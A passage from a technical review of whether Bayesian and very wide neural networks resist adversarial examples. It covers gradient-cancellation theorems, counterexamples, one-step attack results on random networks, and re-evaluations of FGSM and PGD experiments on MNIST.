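- The kernel is a twice-differentiable function $g$ of either the dot product $x \cdot x'$ (the sum of the products of matching entries) or the sum $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^l$ with $l > 1$.

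Under these conditions, the posterior mean of the orthogonal gradient is exactly zero at every point of the subspace, for any number of training points.

The proof starts from the formula for the posterior mean, which is a weighted sum of kernels:

$$m(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n K(x, x_n), \qquad a = (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$$

In the second formula, $K$ is the table of kernel values between training points, $I$ is the identity matrix and $y$ is the list of targets. The coefficients $a_n$ depend on the training data but not on $x$, so only the kernels matter when we differentiate. Let $v$ be a direction at right angles to the subspace. For a dot-product kernel, the slope of the posterior mean in that direction is

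$$v \cdot \nabla m(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\, g'(x \cdot x_n)\,(v \cdot x_n) = 0.$$

Every training point lies in the subspace, so $v \cdot x_n = 0$ and every term is zero. The targets, the noise and the shape of $g$ make no difference.

For kernels based on distance, the same step works when $l = 2$, which covers the widely used Gaussian kernel. The slope then contains $v \cdot (x - x_n)$, which is zero because the difference between two points of a subspace also lies in the subspace. For other exponents, the slope contains the sum of $v_i (x_i - x_{n,i})^{l-1}$, which is not zero in general, so the theorem is stated for more kernels than the proof covers.

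The kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network depends on three dot products: $x \cdot x$, $x \cdot x'$ and $x' \cdot x'$. Differentiating it produces one extra term, which contains $v \cdot x$ and is therefore zero if the attacked input is in the subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues extend the theorem to binary classification. The posterior is no longer Gaussian, but the mean of the score that determines the class is still a weighted sum of kernels, so the same derivation applies.

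### A worked example

Take the line $x_1 = x_2$ again, with the kernel $K(x, x') = (x \cdot x')^2$ and the orthogonal direction $v = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The training points are $(1, 1)$ with target 1 and $(2, 2)$ with target 4, and the noise variance is 1. The kernel values are 4 for the first point with itself, 16 between the two points and 64 for the second with itself. Solving for the coefficients gives $a_1 = 1/69$ and $a_2 = 4/69$, and the posterior mean is

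$$m(x) = \tfrac{1}{69}(x_1 + x_2)^2 + \tfrac{4}{69}(2x_1 + 2x_2)^2 = \tfrac{17}{69}(x_1 + x_2)^2.$$

The prediction at $(1, 1)$ is 0.99, close to the target. It depends only on the sum $x_1 + x_2$, and a step in direction $v$ raises one coordinate by as much as it lowers the other, so the slope across the line is zero.

If the second training point is moved off the line to $(2, 1)$ and its target stays at 4, the coefficients become $a_1 = -10/49$ and $a_2 = 11/49$. The first point still contributes nothing to the slope across the line, but the second does, because $v \cdot x_2 = 0.71$. The slope at $(1, 1)$ is therefore $2 a_2 (x \cdot x_2)(v \cdot x_2) = 2 \times 0.224 \times 3 \times 0.71 = 0.95$.

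| Second training point | $a_2$ | $v \cdot x_2$ | Slope across the line at $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 2)$ | 0.058 | 0 | 0 |
| $(2, 1.9)$ | 0.076 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| $(2, 1)$ | 0.224 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

A small displacement produces a small slope, so the cancellation degrades gradually, but even one training point off the line gives the attacker a direction to follow.

### The symmetry behind the result

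The theorem holds because of a reflection symmetry. Reflecting the plane across the line $x_1 = x_2$ swaps the two coordinates and leaves training points on the line where they are, so any function fits them exactly as well as its mirror image does. The reflection also preserves dot products, so the prior gives both functions the same probability. Each function in the posterior therefore has a mirror image with the same weight and the opposite orthogonal gradient. The 2020 argument lacked this equality of weight.

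The same reasoning shows that infinite width is unnecessary when the data lie in a linear subspace. In a fully connected network, reflecting the input across that subspace has the same effect as reflecting the incoming weights of every first-layer neuron. If those weights have independent normal priors with mean zero and equal variance, the reflection leaves the prior unchanged. It also leaves the likelihood unchanged, because it doesn't move the training inputs. The exact posterior is therefore symmetric at any width, with any amount of data and any training loss. Both of the gradients that an attacker can compute for an averaged prediction then have no component orthogonal to the subspace, because the reflection would reverse that component but the symmetry requires it to stay the same.

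*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proved a closely related result for networks of finite width. The weights attached to a pixel that is always black are multiplied by zero throughout training, so the data provide no information about them and their posterior is the same as their prior. The same is true of any direction in which the training data do not vary. Networks sampled from the posterior therefore have random weights in exactly the directions that Carbone and colleagues consider.

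Izmailov and colleagues treat this as a weakness. If noise makes the corner pixels non-black, each sampled network multiplies the noise by random weights and passes it to the next layer. They compared Bayesian networks sampled with HMC with a single network that uses the most probable weights, which are roughly what ordinary training finds when it penalises large weights. The penalty pushes unused weights to zero, so the corner pixels don't affect the single network's output. On MNIST, the single network withstood noise in the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, while the Bayesian average did not. In an earlier experiment that they cite, a Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than the single network on clean CIFAR-10 images, but on heavily pixelated ones its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

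These corruptions are random and much larger than a typical adversarial change, so the results do not refute a theorem about gradients at clean images. They do show that predictions can be highly sensitive a moderate distance from an image even when the average slope at the image is zero. They also weaken the contrast between fragile single networks and a protected average, because a single network whose weights on the unused directions are zero has no orthogonal gradient to cancel. Izmailov and colleagues note that these weights stay at their random initial values without a penalty. This is one way a trained network can keep a steep orthogonal slope.

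### Data that are shifted, curved or unevenly weighted

The symmetry depends on the data lying in a flat set through the origin, so shifting the data can break it. MNIST's black corner pixels have the value 0, which satisfies the condition. If we invert the colours, the same pixels have the value 1 in every image. The data still do not vary in those directions, but the flat set no longer passes through the origin.

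Suppose a linear model's output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$, the second input is always 1, and the correct output is always 10. The contributions of $w_2$ and $b$ can't be distinguished from the data, so with equal priors each has a posterior mean of 5. The average gradient with respect to the second input is therefore 5, even though that input never varies in training. Inverting the colours of digit images doesn't change how hard the digits are to recognise, but it removes the guarantee that the gradients cancel.

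Curvature can prevent cancellation completely. Suppose every input is scaled to length 1, so that the data lie on a circle or sphere, and the network has ReLU neurons but no constant terms. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, so its slope in the outward direction, orthogonal to the sphere, must equal its output. This is true of every network in the posterior, so if they all predict 3 at some input, they all have an outward slope of 3 there, and so does their average. More data and greater width do not help, because the networks have no opposing outward slopes to cancel.

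Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem requires a flat manifold, but they expect it to hold approximately in many other cases. They argue that for many kernels, only training points near the attacked input influence the prediction, and a smooth manifold is nearly flat over short distances. This argument is reasonable for the Gaussian kernel, which decays rapidly with distance, but less convincing for kernels that do not decay. In the worked example, $(x \cdot x')^2$ gives the training point at $(2, 2)$ more influence over the prediction at $(1, 1)$ than the point at $(1, 1)$ itself. The kernel of a wide ReLU network also grows with the length of the inputs and depends on the angle between them, so distant training points can affect the prediction.

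Another problem is that gradients may not cancel if the kernel weights the inputs unevenly. Bortolussi and colleagues extend their result to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, and note that the kernel may weight some products of pixels more than others. If the kernel depends on $x_1 x'_1 + 2 x_2 x'_2$ instead of the plain dot product, then on the line $x_1 = x_2$ the term that vanished for the dot product becomes $(x'_1 - 2x'_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which is $-0.71$ for a training point at $(1, 1)$. Cancellation still holds for pixels that are always black, because each product involving them is zero whatever its weight, but it does not hold in general for directions that combine several pixels.

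### From the limit to a usable network

For data that do not lie in a linear subspace, the symmetry is unavailable, so any approximate cancellation has to come from the Gaussian-process limit. Hron and colleagues prove that the posterior distributions converge, but they warn that this alone does not imply convergence of averages such as the mean prediction, which requires a further condition on the prior. Convergence of gradients is harder still to establish, because two functions can be close everywhere and have very different slopes. For example, $\sin(1000x)/1000$ never exceeds 0.001, yet its slope at zero is 1. Bortolussi and colleagues assume that the map from a function to its gradient is bounded, which excludes such cases but does not show that real networks avoid them.

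Small experiments do show the predictions converging. Hron and colleagues drew exact posterior samples for networks with three hidden layers and widths of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. As the width grew, the mean and variance of the predictions became indistinguishable from those of the Gaussian process. They obtained the samples by drawing networks at random from the prior and keeping those that fit the data, which left fewer than 9,000 of two million at each width. This method works for tiny data sets but would be far too inefficient for images.

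Image classifiers therefore depend on approximate posteriors, which the theorem does not cover. Both papers list this among their main limitations. According to them, VI should give some protection, but some forms of averaging will not work at all. Bootstrapping, for instance, trains each network on a different random resample of the data. The papers say this makes the networks differ along the manifold rather than at right angles to it, so it does not produce the opposing slopes needed for cancellation.

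Even with an exact posterior, the theorem covers only the mean gradient over infinitely many networks. Bortolussi and colleagues measured both the mean and the variance of the slope using data on the line $x_1 = x_2$. The mean slope across the line was zero for the Gaussian process and close to zero for a network with 512 hidden neurons, but the variance was not.

The slope left after averaging a finite number of networks can matter a great deal when an attacker changes many pixels at once. Suppose an image has 400 orthogonal pixels, and each sampled network's score has an independent, normally distributed slope for each of them, with a typical size of 1 and a mean of exactly zero over the whole posterior. An attacker who moves all these pixels by 0.1 in the worst direction shifts a single network's score by about 32. Averaging 50 fixed networks shrinks the slopes about sevenfold, but an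 attacker who knows those networks can still shift the averaged score by about 4.5. Reducing the shift to 0.1 would take roughly 100,000 networks.

Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that the infinite limit "is never realised in practice" and, more worryingly, that no rigorous test can show how close a given network is to it. Feng and colleagues, who dispute the experiments in both papers, accept the theoretical analysis in that limit but say it does not seem to support the robustness reported for real networks.

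### What a flat average leaves open

If every condition holds, the posterior mean is flat to first order in directions orthogonal to the manifold, so a tiny step away from the manifold changes the prediction by much less than the length of the step. The theorem does not limit the effect of larger steps or remove the gradient along the manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that this gradient can be non-zero when the network has not fitted the data perfectly, and that following it then leads towards realistic inputs with a higher loss.

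Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large step. Changing 500 orthogonal pixels by 0.1 each moves the input a straight-line distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 2.2$. With the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x - x'\|^2/2}$, an orthogonal move of length $t$ multiplies the posterior mean by $e^{-t^2/2}$. The slope is zero at $t = 0$, but at a distance of 2.2 only about 8% of the prediction remains. This change can't reverse the sign of the score, so if a classifier relies on the sign, its answer would stay the same.

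Other kernels give no such protection. Consider an infinitely wide Bayesian network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no constant terms. All the data lie on the horizontal axis. The correct output is $x_1$ to the right of the origin and $1000x_1$ to the left, and the sign of the output determines the class. Two noise-free training points, $(1, 0)$ with target 1 and $(-1, 0)$ with target −1,000, are enough for the posterior mean to match this function everywhere on the axis. With the prior scaled so that $K(x, x) = \|x\|^2$, the posterior mean directly above $(1, 0)$ is

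$$m(1, t) = 1 - \frac{999}{\pi}\,(t - \arctan t), \qquad t \ge 0,$$

and it has the same values below the axis.

| Distance from the axis, $t$ | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 |

This example has infinite width, an exact posterior, and a linear manifold with zero loss everywhere on it. The orthogonal slope at $(1, 0)$ is zero, as the theorem requires, but $(1, 0.25)$ is still an adversarial example. It is a quarter as far away as the nearest change of class along the axis. The steep function on the left is artificial, but it satisfies every condition of the theorem, so the theorem does not imply that a model has no adversarial examples within a given budget.

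Some gradient-based attacks can still succeed, although Carbone and colleagues concluded from their version of the result that all of them would fail. FGSM computes its gradient at the original input, where the orthogonal part is zero, but PGD can start from a random point, which will almost never lie exactly on the manifold. In the example, the vertical slope at $(1, 0.05)$ is about −0.8, and an attack that starts there and follows it moves further from the axis and across the boundary. Bortolussi and colleagues' own plots are consistent with this. For a Gaussian process trained on the line $x_1 = x_2$, the orthogonal slope is zero on the line but not away from it, where its size depends strongly on the assumed noise in the data.

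## Whether cancellation carries over to a single wide network

Most large networks in use are single trained networks, so they have no sampled networks to average. They do have many neurons, and their output is a sum over those neurons. For one hidden layer of $m$ neurons without constant terms,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x), \qquad \nabla f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\phi'(w_i \cdot x)\,w_i.$$

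Here $w_i$ is the vector of incoming weights of neuron $i$, $a_i$ is its outgoing weight and $\phi$ is its activation function. A ReLU neuron is active when its weighted sum is positive. The gradient of a ReLU network is the sum of the active neurons' incoming weight vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's outgoing weight. These terms can point in opposing directions, and a wider network has more of them.

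### Slopes measured on a line

Bortolussi and colleagues looked for this effect in their regression on the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the correct output is $0.2x_1^2 - x_1$. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 16, 64 or 512 ReLU neurons, using either HMC or ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lowers the loss in many small steps. All the networks fitted the data closely. The team then measured the slope of the prediction across and along the line at 70 points. In the table, $\sigma$ is the noise assumed in the training targets for the HMC networks.

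| Training | Width | Average slope across the line | Largest slope across the line | Average slope along the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 16 | 0.434 | 0.806 | 1.55 |
| SGD | 64 | 0.261 | 0.668 | 1.54 |
| SGD | 512 | 0.123 | 0.249 | 1.53 |
| HMC, $\sigma = 0.4$ | 16 | 0.056 | 0.112 | 1.20 |
| HMC, $\sigma = 0.4$ | 64 | 0.061 | 0.084 | 1.20 |
| HMC, $\sigma = 0.4$ | 512 | 0.013 | 0.036 | 1.20 |
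| HMC, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 16 | 0.113 | 0.192 | 1.32 |
| HMC, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 64 | 0.054 | 0.127 | 1.32 |
| HMC, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 512 | 0.048 | 0.090 | 1.33 |

In the ordinary networks, the average slope across the line fell by a factor of 3.5, while the slope along it barely changed. The data determine the slope along the line but not the slope across it, so cancellation would produce this pattern. Bortolussi and colleagues conclude that the infinite-width limit "may also partly benefit" networks trained with SGD, although convergence is much slower.

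In the table, the size of the slope differs clearly between the two methods, but how fast it falls with width does not. From 16 to 512 neurons, the HMC slope fell 4.2-fold at $\sigma = 0.4$ but only 2.4-fold at $\sigma = 0.1$, less than under SGD. The HMC rows are also poor evidence about the effect of width because, by the reflection argument in the previous section, an exact posterior has an average slope of zero across this line at any width, provided that the prior treats both inputs alike. The remaining slopes presumably come from imperfect sampling. Only the three SGD rows are left as evidence about width, and Bortolussi and colleagues give no spread over repeated training runs for them.

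### Why extra neurons do not flatten a random network

A network with random weights shows what width does before training. Suppose the input has $d$ numbers of typical size 1, so its length is $\sqrt{d}$. Each incoming weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/d$, and each outgoing weight is $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ at random. Each neuron's weighted sum $z = w_i \cdot x$ then has a standard normal distribution.

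When we square the output and take the average over random networks, the products of different neurons vanish because their outgoing signs are independent. Only the $m$ squared terms remain, each with a factor of $1/m$. The same happens for the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2] = m \cdot \frac{1}{m} \cdot \mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2] = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 = m \cdot \frac{1}{m} \cdot \mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)^2\,\|w\|^2] = \frac{1}{2}.$$

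Both values are one half because a ReLU neuron is active half the time. Neither depends on the width, and the output and the gradient both have a typical size of about 0.71.

The neurons' contributions to the gradient cancel heavily. With 10,000 neurons, about 5,000 are active, and each contributes a vector of length 0.01. These lengths add up to 50, but the vectors sum to one of length 0.71. The neurons' contributions to the output cancel just as heavily, with sizes that add up to about 40 and a sum that is typically 0.71. Cancellation therefore leaves an attacker with a much smaller gradient to work with, but also a much smaller output to reverse.

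The first-order distance to the decision boundary, $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, is how far the input must move along the gradient to bring the output to zero if the slope stays constant. Here it is about 1. A 784-pixel image has a length of 28 on this scale, so the attacker needs to move the image by about 3.6% of its length.

Dividing by $m$ instead of $\sqrt{m}$ makes the gradient shrink with width, but the output shrinks with it:

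| Outgoing weights | Width | Typical output | Typical gradient length | First-order distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ | 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 | about 1 |
| $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ | 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 | about 1 |
| $\pm 1/m$ | 100 | 0.071 | 0.071 | about 1 |
| $\pm 1/m$ | 10,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | about 1 |

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri also point out that multiplying a layer's weights by a constant in deeper networks doesn't affect how large a change the attacker needs. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a smaller gradient doesn't hinder them unless the computer rounds it to zero.

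Averaging sampled networks has a different effect because they have all learned the same task. Their outputs are similar at real inputs, so averaging preserves the output while opposing slopes cancel. The neurons in a random network don't have similar outputs in this way. Width would protect a single network only if training increased the output faster than the orthogonal gradient.

### What training leaves at its initial value

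When the data lie in a linear subspace, the part of the first-layer weights orthogonal to it keeps its initial value, as the previous section noted, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. For any training input $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is a multiple of $x$, so each update changes $w_i$ by a combination of training inputs, which lies in the subspace. For example, if the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, a neuron might start with weights $(0.8, -0.2)$, which equal $0.3\,(1, 1) + 0.5\,(1, -1)$. Training can change these to $(1.2, 0.2)$, which equal $0.7\,(1, 1) + 0.5\,(1, -1)$. The coefficient of $(1, -1)$ stays at 0.5 however long training on the line continues.

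*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* uses this fact to bound the orthogonal gradient from below. The setting is a two-layer network with the initial weights described above, in which training adjusts only the first layer. Let $\ell$ be the number of orthogonal dimensions and $k$ the number of neurons active at the input $x_0$. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the orthogonal gradient at $x_0$ has a length of at least

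$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m} \cdot \frac{\ell}{2d}}.$$

The bound depends on the width only through $k/m$, the fraction of active neurons, so widening the network doesn't lower the bound. In MNIST, 153 directions account for 95% of the variance. If the images lay exactly in those directions and half the neurons were active, $\ell$ would be 631 and the bound would be 0.45 at every width.

The initial orthogonal weights are as likely to be positive as negative, and training on the subspace neither changes them nor depends on them. The orthogonal gradient averaged over random initialisations is therefore exactly zero at any width. A single network is one draw from this distribution and keeps the orthogonal gradient it started with. In an ensemble of ordinary networks, including a bootstrap ensemble, the members would have opposing slopes if they started from different random weights. This is a reason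 to doubt the claim by Bortolussi and colleagues that bootstrapping gives no protection, because they consider only the resampling of the data.

A persistent gradient still doesn't guarantee a nearby adversarial example. If the network's output is 5 at some image, a slope of 0.45 has to persist for a distance of 11 to bring the output to zero, and the image's length on this scale is only 28. The paper argues that outputs at the training points nearest the boundary grow no faster than about $\log^2 d$, much slower than $\sqrt{d}$. But this comparison helps the attacker only in high dimensions. At $d = 784$, $\log^2 d$ is about 44, which is still larger than $\sqrt{d} = 28$.

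A second theorem in the paper does prove that adversarial examples exist. It also shows that the same direction works for every input in the subspace, with only the step length varying. However, the theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, so the network must have far fewer neurons than there are orthogonal dimensions. With 784 inputs and natural logarithms, this covers networks of at most three neurons. The paper attributes the condition to a limitation of the proof technique, but the theorem still doesn't apply to wide networks.

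The initial gradient is easy to remove. It is proportional to the standard deviation of the initial first-layer weights, so making those weights a tenth as large makes the gradient about a tenth as large. An L2 penalty multiplies the untrained, orthogonal part of the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, less than 1% of that part remains after 50,000 steps.

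The paper tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network, using MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. PGD then needed larger changes to fool the network, whether the changes were orthogonal to the data or unrestricted. Attacks within the data's subspace were almost as easy as before. The benefit therefore came from removing the orthogonal gradient, and it required no extra neurons.

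### One gradient step against random networks

The scaling argument gives the distance to the boundary only if the slope stays roughly constant along the way. Several theorems establish this for random networks. In 2021, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output with high probability. The step has roughly constant length, while the input has length $\sqrt{d}$.

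The proof shows that the output is at most a constant, that the gradient's length is at least a constant, and that the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Within that range the function is nearly linear, so a step of constant length is enough to reverse the output's sign. For smooth activation functions, the width can be up to exponential in $d$. For ReLU networks, it must be above a power of $\log d$ and below roughly $e^{d^{0.24}}$.

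Bubeck and colleagues also tested 100 random ReLU networks of each size on 100 inputs each. In networks with one hidden layer, one step reversed the output's sign every time when the width and the input dimension were both above 50. The gradient's length stayed roughly constant as the width grew, which matches the derivation above.

Their theorem left open whether exponentially wide networks are safer. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, proved that these networks are not safer. Their result has no upper limit on width and covers networks with several layers and a broad class of activation functions. They show that the function is nearly linear along the gradient, which is all the attack needs, rather than in every direction around the input.

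Montanari and Wu's result also applies to Gaussian processes. This doesn't contradict the theorem in the previous section, because that theorem concerns only the mean of a posterior, while Montanari and Wu attack a single random function. An infinitely wide random network is also a single function, so reaching the Gaussian-process limit doesn't protect it.

Depth matters more than width in these results. Bartlett and colleagues extended the one-step attack to ReLU networks of any fixed depth, as long as the narrowest layer isn't too narrow compared with the widest. They also proved that the theorem fails if the depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension. The random network then gives almost every input the same answer, so it has no adversarial examples.

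All these networks are fully connected, whereas image classifiers often use convolutional layers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proved that random convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth have adversarial examples at any width. The proof doesn't provide a way to find them, and its upper bound on their distance from the original input is larger than in the fully connected case.

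Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, closed both gaps by proving that one gradient step of constant length changes the network's answer with probability at least 0.95. Their proof needs additional conditions. The depth must be constant, and the number of channels (the values a layer computes at each image position) can't grow much from one layer to the next or exceed the number of positions. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes the ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. They conjecture that the result also holds for the ReLU.

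### Networks that stay near their initial weights

Random networks haven't learned to classify anything, so these theorems could be irrelevant to trained ones. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to lazy training, in which a network learns its task while its weights stay close to their initial values. Very wide networks can learn this way because many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in the output. The paper calls a two-layer ReLU network lazy if no neuron's incoming weights have moved by more than $C_0/\sqrt{m}$, where $C_0$ is a constant.

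For inputs of length 1, they prove that one gradient step of length about $1/\sqrt{d}$ reverses the network's answer. With high probability over the initial weights, this holds simultaneously for every network within the permitted distance. No training method, including adversarial training (which trains the network on adversarial examples), can then find a robust network in this region.

The theorem requires a width between $d^{2.4}$ and a constant times $e^{d^{0.24}}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, the lower limit is about nine million neurons. If the constant in the upper limit is 1, the two limits are compatible only above roughly three million inputs. The proof is therefore weak evidence about networks of ordinary size, and the experiments matter more.

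Wang and colleagues trained networks of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 neurons to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and stopped training if any neuron moved too far. Every network had a test error below 1%. The smallest successful gradient step shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ when they raised the image size $d$ from 25 to 784 pixels, as the theorem predicts.

They then let the weights move further. The gradients became larger, but the attacker needed a larger change to the input to reverse the answer. If the function is nearly linear, this means the output grew faster than the gradient.

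The effect was sharper with adversarial training. With 784 pixels and a budget of 0.2, PGD reduced accuracy to zero when the neurons had to stay well within about $25/\sqrt{m}$ of their initial weights, where $m$ is the network's width. When the neurons could move slightly beyond that distance, adversarial training produced networks that resisted PGD completely. For a width of 1,000, the distance is 0.79, or about 3% of the length of a neuron's initial weight vector. The task was very easy and robustness was measured only with PGD, but the result suggests that conclusions about lazy networks may not hold for networks whose weights move even a little further.

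### Reconciling the measurements with the theorems

The falling slopes in the two-dimensional experiment don't contradict the theorems. Part of the explanation may be that ordinary SGD trains both layers, while the lower bound on the orthogonal gradient assumes fixed outgoing weights. If the initial incoming weights are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ in the direction across the line, the slope in that direction after training is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation

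$$s\,\sqrt{\sum_{i\ \mathrm{active}} a_i^2},$$

where the $a_i$ are the trained outgoing weights. Each $a_i$ is the sum of its initial value and a learned change. With the usual $1/\sqrt{m}$ scaling, the squares of the initial values add up to about the same total at every width. The learned changes behave differently, because a wider network can spread them over more neurons. If twice as many neurons each change by half as much, they have the same effect on the output, but their squares add up to half the total.

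The slope should therefore fall with width at first and then level off. For example, if the initial weights contribute 0.01 to the squared slope and the learned changes contribute $3/m$, the typical slopes at widths of 16, 64 and 512 are 0.44, 0.24 and 0.13, close to the measured 0.43, 0.26 and 0.12. In this example, even an infinitely wide network would have a slope of 0.10. The two contributions were chosen to match the data, so the example shows only that the measurements are compatible with the slope levelling off. Three widths are too few to tell whether it would do so or continue towards zero.

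The floor depends on the initialisation. If the outgoing weights start at $\pm 1/m$, their squares add up to $1/m$, so the initial contribution also vanishes as the network widens. Training still brings the output up to the size of the targets, so the orthogonal slope shrinks relative to the output, and cancellation does occur within a single network. The same $1/m$ scaling doesn't protect an untrained random network, because its output shrinks along with its slope.

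The experiment also has too few input dimensions to show the effect that the theorems describe. In a random network with $d$ input dimensions, the boundary lies about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length away. That is 71% for two dimensions, which is too large a change to count as adversarial, but 3.6% for 784. With only one orthogonal dimension, the lower bound on the orthogonal gradient is guaranteed to hold with a probability of only $1 - e^{-1/16}$, or about 6%. A small slope in two dimensions is therefore consistent with a large orthogonal gradient in an image classifier.

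In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved that at initialisation the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries grows as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and depends very little on the network's architecture. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this sum determines the damage if the slope stays constant. For example, if a gradient has length 0.71 and normally distributed entries, changing each of 784 inputs by 0.03 can shift the output by about 0.5. With 150,528 inputs, the number in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change to each input can shift the output by about 6.6, even though the gradient has the same length.

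In their experiments, the dependence on input dimension persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, and disappeared only under strong regularisation. They also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and suggest that networks may revert to something like their initial gradients away from the training data. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) likewise found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input dimension rises, across several image datasets and architectures. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the architecture of the networks.

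None of the one-step theorems covers a network whose weights have moved far from their initial values. Bartlett and colleagues say it is an open question whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour that makes random networks so easy to attack.

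## The experiments on Bayesian networks and their re-evaluation

In 2020 Carbone and colleagues attacked Bayesian image classifiers with FGSM and PGD and found that the attacks changed very few answers. Four years later Feng and colleagues corrected the attack code and cut the accuracy of such networks almost to zero. But the two sets of results are not fully comparable, and Bayesian networks still show a large advantage in a revised version of the original experiments.

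### Gradients that shrink with more samples

Carbone and colleagues used MNIST and Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format. Their HMC networks had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and their VI networks had three layers of 512. Both kinds classified about 95% of the MNIST test images correctly. On Fashion MNIST, the HMC networks classified about 89% correctly and the VI networks about 92%.

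For 1,000 test images, they averaged the loss gradients of a growing number of sampled networks and plotted every entry of the average. The gradients of single networks were far from zero. With 100 samples, the entries of the average had settled around zero, which took fewer samples with HMC than with VI.

Cancellation would produce this result, but an average of 100 gradients can look close to zero even if the gradients share a small common component. To rule that out, one would have to check whether the magnitude of the average keeps falling as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of gradients $n$ grows, or levels off.

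In a smaller experiment, Carbone and colleagues trained HMC networks on the half-moons data, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. The averaged loss gradient shrank as the number of hidden neurons grew from 32 to 512 and the number of training points from 5,000 to 15,000. Cancellation could explain this, but so could saturation, which also shrinks the loss gradient when a network fits its data better.

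It is also unclear how well the samples represent the posterior. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference raised this question about the paper by Carbone and colleagues. For the MNIST network, HMC followed each path for ten steps of size 0.002. If the random pushes had the usual unit size, a typical weight moved by only about 0.02 between samples, so successive networks were probably very similar.

### Random noise as the stronger attack

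Carbone and colleagues then attacked 500 images with a budget of 0.1. They used 250 posterior samples for each gradient, and PGD took 15 steps. For comparison, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 0.1. The table gives the percentage of images that the network still classified correctly.

| Data and posterior | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
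| MNIST, VI | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion MNIST, VI | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, noise did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues concluded that vanishing gradients had made FGSM and PGD ineffective. They were right about the attacks, but the noise stayed within the same budget, so the networks in those rows must have had adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

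For the HMC network on MNIST, noise caused errors on 75 of the 500 images and PGD on 15. At least 60 images therefore had a misclassified version within the budget that PGD failed to find. The network's robust accuracy was at most 85%, not the 97% measured with PGD, and it was probably much lower, because random noise is an inefficient way to find adversarial examples.

The size of the gap suggests that many gradients were exactly zero, so that FGSM left those images unaltered and accuracy stayed near its clean value. If averaging had instead left gradients with meaningless signs, FGSM would have acted as random noise, and accuracy should have been near 85% rather than the 96.0% observed. When Feng and colleagues re-evaluated the HMC network, they measured a clean accuracy of 95.89%. With only 500 images, this is within sampling error of both 96.0% and 97.0%.

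Exact zeros suggest rounding, because opposing gradients from 250 networks can nearly cancel but will almost never sum to exactly zero in all 784 entries.

The 2020 table also included no ordinary network. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the experiment therefore could not support the conclusion that Bayesian networks are more robust than ordinary ones.

### Width and accuracy

In their largest experiment, Carbone and colleagues trained more than 1,000 Bayesian networks with different settings and attacked them with FGSM. They measured robustness by the largest change in any class's predicted probability, averaged over the images. Under HMC, more accurate networks were also more robust, and robustness rose as width increased from 128 to 512 neurons. Accurate networks with ordinary training tended to be less robust. The results for VI were mixed. Robustness seemed to fall as accuracy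 rose, but greater width sometimes helped on MNIST.

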